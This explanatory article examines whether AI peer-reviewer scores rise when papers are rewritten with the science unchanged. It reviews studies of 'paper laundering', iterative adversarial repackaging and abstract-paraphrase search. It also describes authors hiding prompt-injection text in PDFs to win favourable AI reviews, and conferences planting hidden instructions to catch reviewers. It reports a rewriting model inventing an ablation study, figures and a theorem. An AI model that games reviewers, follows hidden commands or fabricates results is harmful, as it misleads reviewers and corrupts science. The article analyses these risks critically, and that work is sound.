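# Raising AI Peer-Review Scores by Rewriting: Can Automated Scoring Be Trusted for Scientific Quality?

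## What is an AI reviewer, and where do its scores count?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. An AI reviewer is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) instructed to read a scientific paper and return a written review and scores. Interest in such systems has grown with the number of papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*), and each one needs several qualified people to read it.

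Several research groups have found that AI reviewers' scores tend to rise when someone rewrites a paper, even if its methods, data and results stay the same. Partly for this reason, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's systems should not produce reviews at all. How serious this weakness is depends on what the scores are and how people use them.

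### From submission to decision

Computer science conferences review full papers, and acceptance at a leading one often carries as much prestige as a journal article. The 2026 round of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) followed the usual process. Authors submitted in September 2025, and reviewers then had about three weeks to read their assigned papers. Each paper received roughly four reviews. Under the ICLR reviewer guide, a review should include a summary, strong and weak points, a recommendation with reasons, and questions for the authors. Authors saw the reviews on 11 November and had three weeks to respond and revise their papers, during which reviewers could change their assessments. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion and can call a meeting about borderline cases. ICLR (2026)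 accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%.

Each reviewer also gives an Overall rating, the single number that recommends acceptance or rejection. Baumann and colleagues, who worked with ICLR 2026 papers, report it on a scale from 1 to 10. ICML uses six steps and describes each one on its form:

| ICML rating | Label | What the form describes, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept | Technically flawless, exceptional impact |
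| 5 | Accept | Technically solid, high impact in at least one area |
| 4 | Weak accept | Solid advance, with weaknesses that limit its impact |
| 3 | Weak reject | Clear merits, but the weaknesses outweigh them |
| 2 | Reject | For instance technical flaws, weak evaluation, or writing too poor to follow |
| 1 | Strong reject | For instance well-known results, or no identifiable contribution |

Papers' scores on such scales are close together. At ICML 2026, papers scored about 3.3 on average, with a standard deviation of just over 0.7, so an increase of half a point moves a paper ahead of many others.

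Area chairs have discretion over which papers are accepted, but they rely on what the reviewers wrote and scored. During the ICLR 2026 discussion, somebody exploited a security hole in the reviewing platform and published the names of reviewers and authors. Reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the discussion and appointed new area chairs, who had to work out how the discussion would probably have ended. According to ICLR, acceptances still followed the reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years.

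### How an AI reviewer produces a score

In the simplest setup, which Baumann and colleagues used for their tests, the model receives a PDF of the paper and instructions on what to judge. It returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. The instructions often borrow a venue's rubric. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment that gave six OpenAI models prompts built from the reviewer guidelines of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The models had to score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality and impact.

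A language model writes a review one fragment of text at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities that depend on the instructions, the paper, and the review so far. It produces the rating the same way, with no separate formula that adds points for a sound proof or subtracts them for a missing comparison.

The picking involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same model can give the same PDF two different ratings. This variation is called reviewer noise, and it has to be separated from the effect of a rewrite to tell whether the rewrite changed a score. Verma's team had each model write three independent reviews of every manuscript and repeated this at several settings.

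A rubric also doesn't determine how generous the model will be, so an "accept" from an AI reviewer means little until somebody has compared it with real decisions. Verma's team took its 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, and didn't give the models a target acceptance rate. Four of the six models accepted nearly everything, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds.

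*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more elaborate systems, which divide the work among several models (one for methods, one for experiments, one for novelty) or look up related literature while they read. For systems that review content, the outside tools it lists are literature collections, knowledge graphs and PDF parsers. None of these reruns an experiment. If a table reports a four-point improvement, an AI reviewer can assess whether the comparison was fair but cannot check whether the improvement is real. Human reviewers also judge the science from the paper's account of it, and ICML does not even require them to read the appendices, but they bring their own experience of the field.

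### Where the output enters

AI probably enters peer review most often in the least visible way, when a reviewer with a deadline pastes the paper into a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, labelled 15,899 of them (21%) "AI-generated". Baumann and colleagues checked the labels, but these are still a classifier's guesses and can be wrong in both directions. Some reviews in the human group may have had AI help. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often mistook a person's review for a machine's after a language model had only polished it.

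That 21% is based on the prose of the reviews, so it doesn't show how many scores came from a chatbot. A reviewer may have decided on a 4 and asked the chatbot to write the review, or may have copied the chatbot's score along with its text, and no text detector can tell which happened.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both flagged as entirely machine-written. They did not discard those reviews automatically, because they considered the detectors far from perfect and did not want to punish reviewers whose judgement was sound. A rating that came from a chatbot could therefore count like any other unless the area chair discounted it.

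Some venues officially use AI in peer review. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper in its 2026 round, and NeurIPS and EMNLP, two other large conferences, are running experiments this year. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has tested whether several AI reviewers can assess a paper's soundness, and is deploying one of them.

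Screening submissions before or alongside review is a more limited use. ICLR's organisers searched submissions automatically for references to publications that do not exist. The tool raised many false alarms, such as flagging foreign-language titles that authors had translated, so the organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. This kind of help is far easier to trust than a judgement of a paper's importance, because a person can check a reference in a minute.

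The most extreme case is Agents4Science, a 2025 conference designed to have AI systems as both the main authors and the referees. Baumann and colleagues took the reviewer agents for their rewriting tests from the published work on the conference.

Rules on reviewers' private use of language models differ by venue. Kim and colleagues surveyed the rules for 2025 and 2026 and found four broad groups. Some conferences ban the models outright, as ICML did in 2025. Others, including CHI and the journal *Nature*, permit them only for help with language. NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers use a model to understand background concepts, and ICLR 2026 relied on disclosure and responsibility instead of listing forbidden uses. All of them expect reviewers to make their own judgements.

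### ICML 2026: two policies and an experiment

ICML tried out two policies at once on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy prohibited any use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

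The organisers also ran a randomised experiment on papers whose authors accepted either policy. They randomly assigned a tenth of these (1,686 papers) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. The two groups had nearly identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and mean scores (3.31 and 3.32). Within 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy, scores under the two policies differed by an average of 0.002 points. Almost the only difference in the main comparison was that reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

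The experiment compared two policies, neither of which let a model judge the paper, so its result doesn't show that AI scores are harmless. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban (165 of 732) admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The survey drew 1,486 answers from a committee of nearly 20,000 and excluded people the organisers had already caught, so the true rates could well differ.

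Kim and colleagues point out that the policies did change behaviour. In a sample they ran through Pangram's detector, it classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers randomly switched to the ban, against 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Because the difference is about 22 percentage points, only around a fifth of any shift in scores from AI drafting would show up in the averages. The experiment makes it unlikely that ordinary, mostly assistive use has a large effect on scores, but it provides little evidence about a venue that takes its ratings from a model.

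The organisers enforced the ban. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers had broken it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers detected violations. They placed an instruction in each PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Software drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, and a person inspected every match. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

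The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference rejected the papers of the 398 who were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review in return for submitting. The trap works only on reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the AI's answer back nearly unchanged. It caught 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted to violations. This suggests that most violations went unnoticed, although the first figure is a share of reviews and the second is a share of people.

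### Hidden instructions and visible rewriting

Authors can also hide instructions in their papers, as the organisers do, to get better reviews. In 2025 readers discovered papers with invisible text that told language models to write a favourable review. Computer scientists call this prompt injection, which means hiding a command in material that the model is only supposed to read. Wang and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which such commands raised AI scores. ICML forbids authors to hide commands and rejects papers in which it finds them. In 2026 NeurIPS hid its own instructions in papers to catch reviewers. One reviewer told a reporter that he had at first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the instructions (The Scientist, 2026).

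Presentation-only rewriting changes a paper's wording, framing or order and leaves the methods, data and results alone. Human readers see the same text as the model, and none of it is addressed to the model. Venues allow this for good reason, since researchers have always edited their papers and many write in a second language. Baumann and colleagues note that an author could have a language model rewrite a paper to raise its scores from AI reviewers, and openly acknowledge the help, without breaking any current conference policy.

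That permission has limits. ICLR announced that it would reject papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it, and it holds authors responsible for any false claim, no matter who or what wrote it. A rewrite that invents a finding is misconduct. But a disclosed rewrite that keeps to the facts breaks no rule, and a search for hidden text will not find it.

### What a valid score would do

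Researchers who study measurement call a score valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A valid score of scientific quality should change when the science gets better or worse, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Consistency alone doesn't make a score valid. A model that gave every paper a 7 on every run would have no reviewer noise, but its scores would be useless for telling good papers from bad ones.

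Baumann and colleagues make a version of the second demand a condition for any automation of peer review: nobody should be able to raise scores trivially without improving the scientific content. The demand that scores "stay still" is slightly too strict if taken literally, because ICML's form rates presentation separately from soundness, significance and originality, and a reviewer who could not follow a muddled paper may fairly score a clear version higher. But the assessment of whether the proof holds or the experiment supports the claim should not change.

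The demand about wording is also much easier to test. Checking whether scores follow quality requires an independent measure of quality, and Baumann and colleagues hold that no ground truth for it exists. Testing the effect of wording requires only two versions of a paper with the same science, regardless of how good the science is.

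## How can a test tell gaming from a better paper?

Most tests of the effect of wording use a paired design. Researchers have a language model rewrite a paper, then give the two versions separately to the same AI reviewer with the same rubric. The score shift is the rewrite's mean rating minus the original's. If the original gets 4, 4 and 5 in three reviews and the rewrite gets 5 every time, the score shift is about 0.67 points.

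The test needs to compare two versions of the same paper because papers that differ in style usually differ in other ways too. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if confident papers score differently from cautious ones by other authors, the gap could come from the research. Two versions of one paper share the same topic, proofs and experiments, so the effects of these cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The effect of most of what a model may remember about the paper from its training cancels out too, since the model would remember it for both versions.

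A higher score after a rewrite doesn't prove gaming. The rewrite may have changed the science, the reviewer may have given a higher score the second time by chance, or the paper may really have improved.

### What to compare the rewrite with

Comparing a rewrite's score with the original's shows whether an author gains by rewriting. But the difference in scores can reflect any change the rewriting model made, intended or not.

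Macharla Vasu's team therefore had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers twice, once with more confident wording and once with more cautious wording, and compared the two versions. They later scored the originals as well. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reviewer, the originals averaged 5.29, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the cautious ones 4.52. Anyone who compared only the cautious rewrites with the originals would have attributed the whole 0.77-point drop to caution. But the two rewrites differed by only 0.22 points, so something else about the rewriting lowered both scores by about half a point. One possible cause is that the team told the model to delete all references to appendices, which the originals presumably kept.

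### A formal definition of gaming

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, state what a rewrite must do to count as gaming. Call the original manuscript x and the rewrite x′. Let f be the AI reviewer's rating, and let V be the rating that a consensus of responsible expert reviewers would give. The rewrite games the reviewer if

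|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε, while f(x′) is much higher than f(x).

The tolerance ε allows for noise in human reviewing. Li and colleagues also require the text to still read like ordinary scientific writing. They express this as a limit on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and a rewrite raises the AI rating from 4 to 6. The rewrite has gamed the reviewer if experts would raise their rating only from 4 to 4.2. If they would raise it to 5.5, the higher AI rating reflects a better paper. Under this definition, an AI reviewer can reward good writing as long as experts would too. A rewrite can also count as gaming even if it changes the paper's meaning, provided experts consider the two versions about equally good.

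Li and colleagues assume V stays constant and do not measure it. They don't give ε a value either. If ε is as wide as the disagreement between human reviewers, it could easily be a point or more, and a rewrite that experts consider half a point better would then count as no better.

Measuring V would take many expert reviews, so researchers instead try to keep the scientific content the same and assume that its merit also stays the same. Their experiments are therefore only as reliable as their checks that the rewriting didn't change the content.

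### Keeping the science fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, set limits on what the rewriting system may touch. They study adversarial repackaging, their name for repeated rewriting guided by the AI reviewer's own comments, and they divide each paper into three zones:

| Zone | What it contains | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Abstract, introduction, related work, discussion, conclusion | Rewrite, without adding claims that the paper doesn't support |
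| Limited | Descriptions of methods, analysis of results | Rephrase and reorganise, keeping the facts |
| Fixed | Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs, numerical results | Nothing |

This protects the evidence well but the claims drawn from it much less well, as the team's own audit shows. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), and a pair passed if its total averaged at least 8 out of 10. Only 20 pairs passed. Experimental setup scored 1.93 on average and method 1.87, but conclusions and main claims scored 0.97.

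Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with unchanged science, because the low marks fall mostly on framing. That seems too generous, since results and evidence averaged only 1.60 in the audit, although they belong to the fixed zone and should have scored close to 2. The pass mark is also lenient, because a pair can pass with 8 points even if all three people agree that its main claims are materially different. Changed claims matter to reviewers, who judge soundness at ICLR partly by whether the evidence supports the claims. If a rewrite makes bigger claims on the same evidence, its soundness score should, if anything, go down.

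New text in the free zone can also add substance. In the case Yang and colleagues describe most fully, the AI review criticized the paper's lack of an analysis of computational complexity. The system added one to the discussion, and the criticism disappeared from the next review. No table or equation had changed, but the paper now contained the missing analysis, so it's hard to call the AI reviewer fooled on that point.

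Li's team restricts the editing far more. They rewrite only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of the text in their conference papers, and leave the rest unchanged. One of their three kinds of rewrite must preserve meaning, so they use a language model to check whether each new abstract is equivalent to the original, and discard those that fail. But the same model wrote the new abstracts, and if it missed a change in meaning while writing, it could easily miss it again while checking.

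The other two kinds of rewrite have no such filter. In one, the model writes a new abstract from a summary of the paper, with instructions to stay faithful to it. The other is designed to exaggerate the paper's contributions. An expert who noticed the exaggeration might well mark the paper down, so V could change there too, in the opposite direction from the AI score.

Macharla Vasu's team lets the model rewrite the whole paper, section by section, and then measures how much has changed:

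- Semantic similarity. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the closest passage in the other version. The averages were between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match.
- Term overlap. This compares how often words and word pairs occur in the two versions, giving more weight to distinctive terms. It came to between 0.992 and 0.998.
- AlignScore, a program that estimates how far one text supports the statements in another. The team ran it in both directions and got averages between 0.895 and 0.982.

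The first two numbers are less reassuring than they look because between 57% and 80% of the sentences were identical in both versions, which alone pushes similarity towards 1. Changing one sentence from "improves accuracy" to "does not improve accuracy" would hardly affect an average over an entire paper, but it could reverse the main finding.

AlignScore is more sensitive, and it gave the cautious rewrites their lowest score, 0.895. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues deleted hedges (words such as "may" that weaken a claim) and boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen it) from the texts and reran the program, the score rose to 0.935. They conclude that AlignScore reacts strongly to these words. That is fair, but more than half of the shortfall remained after the deletion. A hedge may also be more than style, because "the method reduces errors" and "the method may reduce errors" are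 different claims, and the evidence might justify only one of them.

Baumann and colleagues' test of paper laundering, their name for a single automatic rewrite that raises AI scores without improving the science, has the loosest control. They gave the model the paper's complete source file and the AI review, and afterwards analysed which words had changed. Most edits were stylistic. The more substantial ones were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A higher score for a version with such additions doesn't reflect better science, but that version no longer has the same content as the original.

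These checks miss different problems, so a careful study would keep the evidence fixed, run a program such as AlignScore sentence by sentence instead of averaging over the paper, and have people compare the claims. Yang's audit suggests that the last step matters most, because the versions diverged in their claims.

### Reviewer noise

A small score shift may just be reviewer noise. To measure this noise, Macharla Vasu's team had each of six models review 10 papers 10 times. They calculated the standard deviation of each paper's ratings, which measures how far a typical rating is from that paper's average. It was about 0.5 points for four of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL), 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

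If s is this standard deviation and each version gets n reviews, the standard error of one paper's score shift is

s × √(2/n).

The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' averages. With eight reviews per version, the standard error of the shift is about 0.25 points for a model with s = 0.49 and 0.62 points for one with s = 1.24. If rewriting had no effect, the shift would fall within about two standard errors of zero 95% of the time. A one-point rise on a single paper is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance with the steadier model, but is within the range chance produces with the noisier one.

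Either more reviews per paper or more papers would reduce this uncertainty. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose more papers. They appear to have used one review per version, which makes any single comparison nearly useless, because with s = 1.24 the standard error for one paper is 1.75 points. For the average over 504 papers, it is about 0.08 points. They also used a sign test, which ignores the size of each difference and measures only whether one version wins more often than chance would explain.

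The study's results include an example of noise that looks like an effect. In a second pair of rewrites, one version used wording typical of native English speakers and the other used wording typical of proficient non-native speakers. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of the two versions differed by 1.20 points on average, ignoring direction, but noise of 1.24 points per review would by itself produce an average gap of about 1.4. The differences also went both ways almost equally often, with the native version ahead in 33% of papers and behind in 32%.

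Yang and colleagues report much less noise: 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably partly because they set the temperature to 0.1 for the Claude models, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues left every model at its default. Yang's figures also come from only three reviews per paper, which tends to underestimate the spread. Reviewer noise depends on the model and its settings, so a figure measured in one study can't be used in another.

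### Choosing the best of many rewrites

Noise is a bigger problem when a system tries many rewrites and keeps the highest-scoring one. Li and colleagues' search usually produces 20 abstracts per paper, four in each of five rounds, and scores each abstract by the mean of six reviews.

Even if all 20 abstracts are exactly as good as the original, the highest-scoring one will tend to appear better. With s = 0.49, the mean of six reviews has a standard deviation of 0.49/√6, or 0.20 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner will appear about 0.37 points better than the original (1.87 × 0.20). With s = 1.24, it will appear about 0.95 points better.

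Longer searches make this worse. In an extra run on one paper, Li and colleagues extended the search to 50 rounds, or 200 abstracts, with eight reviews each. If all 200 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be about 0.48 points above the average at s = 0.49, even with the additional reviews.

Once the search has picked a winner, a test can review it again and count only the new reviews, so that the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. Li and colleagues seem to do this, since they base their results on eight reviews per version, whereas the search used six. But they also report the best of their three kinds of rewrite for each paper, which brings back some of the problem by giving every paper three chances to score well by luck.

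Yang and colleagues do not describe fresh reviews of the winning version in their main experiment. They argue that noise cannot explain their average gain of 1.21 points, because it is several times larger than the variation between repeat reviews. That comparison leaves out the effect of selecting the highest-scoring version, but this effect is too small to explain the gain. Their system runs for up to eight rounds with three reviews each, and at their highest noise level of 0.28 points, the best of eight equally good versions would gain only about 0.23 points by luck.

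They also came close to a fresh review by getting three new reviews of each finished rewrite from AI reviewers that had not guided the search. The average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 on the same papers from the reviewers that had guided it. Some of the difference may be luck, and some may be because the rewrites were fitted to what one model scores highly.

The choice of papers can also introduce selection bias. Li and colleagues sort papers by their original AI rating and find that the lowest-rated ones are the easiest to raise. If the same reviews are used to place a paper in the low group and to set its baseline, some papers will be there because their reviews happened to be harsh, and their scores would rise on a second reading without any rewriting. This effect should be modest with eight reviews per paper, but in a study that used a single review for both purposes, it could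 look like an effect of rewriting.

### What counts as a success

Studies often report an attack success rate, the share of papers whose scores a rewrite raised. They disagree on what a success is:

| Study | Criterion | Average gain covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Mean rating rises by at least one point | All papers |
| Li and colleagues, loose | Mean rating rises at all | Not reported for this criterion |
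| Li and colleagues, strict | Mean rating rises, and the rise is significant at 5% | Successes only |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | One version gets the higher rating more often, by a sign test | All papers |
| Baumann and colleagues | Mean rating rises across all papers in a condition | All papers |

A threshold of one point is easy to understand, and a rise of that size could matter for a decision. The chance that a useless rewrite reaches it depends on the noise. With three reviews per version, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, that chance would be less than 1% at s = 0.49 but about 16% at s = 1.24. The rating scale also matters, because the ICLR form they used offers only the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. If two of the three reviews move up one step, the mean rises by 1.33 when both start at 3, which meets the threshold, but by only 0.67 when both start at 5, which does not.

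At the 5% significance level, a useless rewrite would pass only one time in 20, whatever the noise, but the required rise in score grows with the noise. With eight reviews per version, it is roughly 0.4 points at s = 0.49 and a full point at s = 1.24, so a small but reliable effect on a noisy reviewer would usually count as a failure.

Li and colleagues' looser criterion, any rise in score, proves very little. Leaving ties aside, about half of all useless rewrites would meet it. With three useless rewrites per paper, the original would score highest only a quarter of the time, so about 75% of papers would have at least one rewrite that met the criterion. Li and colleagues report just over 60% for their best of three. Ties would lower the 75%, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 60% is no evidence of an effect by itself. Their strict criterion gives much better evidence,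 because luck would produce somewhere between 5% and 14% for the best of three, and they found about 38%.

The average gains in the last column of the table can't be compared directly because they cover different sets of papers. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 1.31 points for one of their reviewers, but only over papers that met the strict criterion. Baumann and colleagues' average of 0.45 points covers every paper they rewrote, including the ones whose scores fell. Suppose that 38 of 100 papers met Li and colleagues' criterion and gained an average of 1.31 points, while the other 62 didn't change on average. The gain over all 100 papers would then be 0.50 points. The two methods could therefore be nearly equal in strength, even though one reported average is about three times the other.

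The average gain among successes can be large even when rewriting has no effect. Suppose a rewrite does nothing to the scores, the reviewer has s = 1.24, and each version gets eight reviews. One paper in 20 will still pass the significance test by luck. Only papers whose scores rise by about a point or more can pass, so their average gain would be nearly 1.3 points.

Decision flips, where two versions of a paper fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold, need similar care, because counting them in only one direction can make noise look like a serious bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version in 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version in 10.9%, so nearly all of those flips were noise.

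### Checking that the test can find a bias

When a test finds no effect, either there was none to find or the test was too weak to detect it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had this problem with their native and non-native versions, because none of the six models' overall ratings significantly favored either one. Perhaps the difference doesn't affect the models' ratings, but the two versions may also have been too similar for any reviewer to tell apart.

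The standard solution is a positive control, which checks that a test detects an effect the researchers know is there. The team built a biased reviewer by instructing each model to give substantial weight to linguistic style and to let it affect the overall rating. The instruction didn't mention native speakers. The team then repeated the comparison on 126 papers.

GPT-5.5 now preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the other one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all four results were statistically significant. These models could tell the versions apart, so their original lack of preference means that the difference didn't affect their ratings under the normal instructions. Qwen3 VL (1.7) and GLM 4.7 (1.0) showed no significant preference even when told to weigh style. They may have ignored the instruction, or the test may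 not work on them. Either way, their lack of preference under the normal instructions is only weak evidence that style doesn't affect their ratings.

The biased instructions were also much shorter than the normal ones and left out the review criteria, which could have caused the change by itself. The team can rule this out only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model they tested with shorter but neutral instructions. None of the three neutral versions produced a preference. The control also planted a strong bias, so it shows that the test can detect a reviewer who openly favours polished English, but it might still miss a slight preference.

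Yang and colleagues use a language model to judge which of two reviews is more favourable. As a control, they tested it on pairs of human reviews of the same paper whose ratings differed by at least three points, with the ratings removed. It correctly identified the review with harsher criticism in 93% to 96% of pairs, depending on the year, and the one with weaker praise in 85% to 91%.

### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

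Even with perfect controls, a paper may deserve its higher score if the rewrite made it easier to follow. Calling that gaming would be unfair to the author and would wrongly fault the AI reviewer.

Baumann and colleagues agree that language models can help authors with readability and grammar. They distinguish this from paper laundering, where the rewrite is unsupervised, adds no experiments, and is tailored to the AI reviewer's preferences. They add that authors who launder a paper risk accidental plagiarism or misconduct. If everyone rewrites for the same reviewer, papers also become more alike, even if each one becomes clearer.

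These are good reasons not to launder papers, but they don't quite answer the objection. A rewrite can aim at the reviewer's preferences and still make the paper clearer, so part of the higher score could be deserved.

Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can justify a better review, but argue that the changes they saw go beyond this. In their main example, the AI reviewer first criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The rewrite described the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer then listed this as a strength, while keeping a milder form of the criticism. The rating for the paper's contribution rose from 2 to 3 out of 4. It is hard to see how clearer prose could make the two datasets better evidence. However, this is one paper that the researchers chose to illustrate their point, and the same rewrite also added the complexity analysis.

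Comparing the scores for different qualities is a more systematic test. If an AI reviewer only gave credit for clarity, its presentation score should rise and its soundness score should mostly stay the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found roughly this pattern for native wording: four of the six models rated it as clearer, and the overall rating didn't change. But confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence with all six models. Li and colleagues also found that successful rewrites raised soundness and contribution more than presentation. The rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, but Li and colleagues measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model, and predictable text isn't necessarily clear.

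This is fairly strong evidence against the clarity explanation, but that explanation can still be defended. A reader who can't follow a proof may reasonably doubt that it is sound, and a better explanation may remove that doubt. In that case a higher soundness score would be right, even though the proof is the same. Yang and colleagues concede that the same edit can be honest clarification or manipulation, depending on whether the new framing fits the science.

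Settling this requires measuring V, by having experts rate both versions for merit without knowing which is the original. None of the four papers appears to report such ratings. Yang's audit comes closest, since its readers didn't know which version was which, but they judged whether the content was the same, not how good it was.

Such a study would be laborious but possible. Suppose, for illustration, that experts' ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If three experts rated each version of 60 papers, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper, the average difference between the two versions' ratings would have a standard error of about 0.16 points. That would be precise enough to tell whether a one-point rise in the AI score comes with a rise of most of a point in the experts' ratings or almost no rise, but not to judge any single rewrite. The study would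 take 360 reviews, less than half a percent of the number ICLR collected in 2026.

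## How much can rewriting alone raise an AI reviewer's score?

Several groups have measured how much rewriting raises an AI reviewer's score, and the gain depends mainly on how much effort goes into the rewriting. A single automatic rewrite raises the average rating by between a quarter and half a point on a 10-point scale. Searching through many versions of the abstract gains about the same, averaged over all papers. A system that repeatedly revises the whole paper in response to the AI reviewer's comments gains about a point or more. Without expert ratings of both the original and rewritten versions, nobody can tell how much of the gain a paper deserves.

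These figures need some caution because more than a quarter of the papers in the largest experiment got a higher rating on a later reading without any edits.

### One automatic rewrite

In the simplest test, Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had a language model rewrite each one in a single pass, guided by an AI review. The AI reviewer then rated the result. Nobody checked the text in between, and the system didn't try again if the score fell.

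The team tested two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), four sets of instructions and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, the mean rating rose by 0.45 points. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and more papers' ratings rose than fell with each reviewer. In one set of instructions, the team told the rewriting model to steer AI reviewers through word choice, but the other three sets also raised scores. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers.

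The team appears to have used one review per version, but chance is unlikely to explain the average of 0.45 points. If reviewer noise was about 0.5 points, the standard error over 60 papers would be only about 0.09.

It is less clear that style produced the increase. The model was told to resolve every weakness in the review and was allowed to add text and references. It had to keep the figures and tables and stay close to the original length, and it couldn't run any experiments. If a reviewer had listed a missing experiment as a weakness, the model could only discuss the existing results or make something up.

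Rewriting sometimes added made-up content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. They found stylistic changes, such as more confident abstracts, but also new material. One paper now contained an ablation study (an experiment that varies parts of a method to see which matter) with invented accuracy figures. Another had a new theorem with no corresponding proof in the original, and a third had a section that answered the reviewer's questions with generic explanations.

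Five papers are too few to estimate how common fabrication was, since one case in five is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The team also doesn't appear to report a separate average for papers without such additions. The 0.45-point gain is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a careless author would get from an unchecked rewrite, but not of the effect of wording alone.

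Yang and colleagues later repeated the method using Claude models for both rewriting and reviewing. The average gain was 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of model probably explains part of the gap between these gains and 0.45, because Baumann and colleagues also found that their GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did.

### Searching over the abstract

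Instead of relying on a single rewrite, an author can search for a higher score by producing many versions, scoring each one and building on the best. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, applied this search only to the abstract. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, a language model paraphrases the abstract, an AI reviewer scores the paper with each paraphrase, and the scores guide the next attempt. The search runs for 32 steps with eight candidates each, which means 256 abstracts and more than 2,000 calls to a language model for one paper.

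Yang and colleagues tried a smaller version of Kaneko's search, with eight rounds of three candidates. They also gave the rewriting model the full text of the reviews, while Kaneko's method uses only the scores. The mean rating rose by 0.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5. Luck in choosing the best of 24 abstracts could account for about 0.3 points of the first gain and 0.1 of the second, if each abstract got three reviews and nobody reviewed the winner again. The original search tries more than ten times as many abstracts, so this smaller test is only weak evidence about how well the original works.

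Li and colleagues provide a fuller test of abstract-only rewriting. They used 100 papers from three sources:

- 40 papers by human authors that ICLR rejected in 2025, half of them borderline cases and half clear rejections
- 40 AI-generated papers that Agents4Science rejected in the same year
- 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, which had accepted all of them

The main results cover only the 80 rejected papers. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each both rewrote and reviewed papers. With the best of the three kinds of rewrite for each paper, scores rose statistically significantly for about 38% of papers. Among those papers, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

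If the other papers' scores didn't change on average, the average gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.50 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.33 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The true averages may be a little higher, since a paper can gain something without passing the test. Either way, they are close to the gains Yang and colleagues found with their reduced search.

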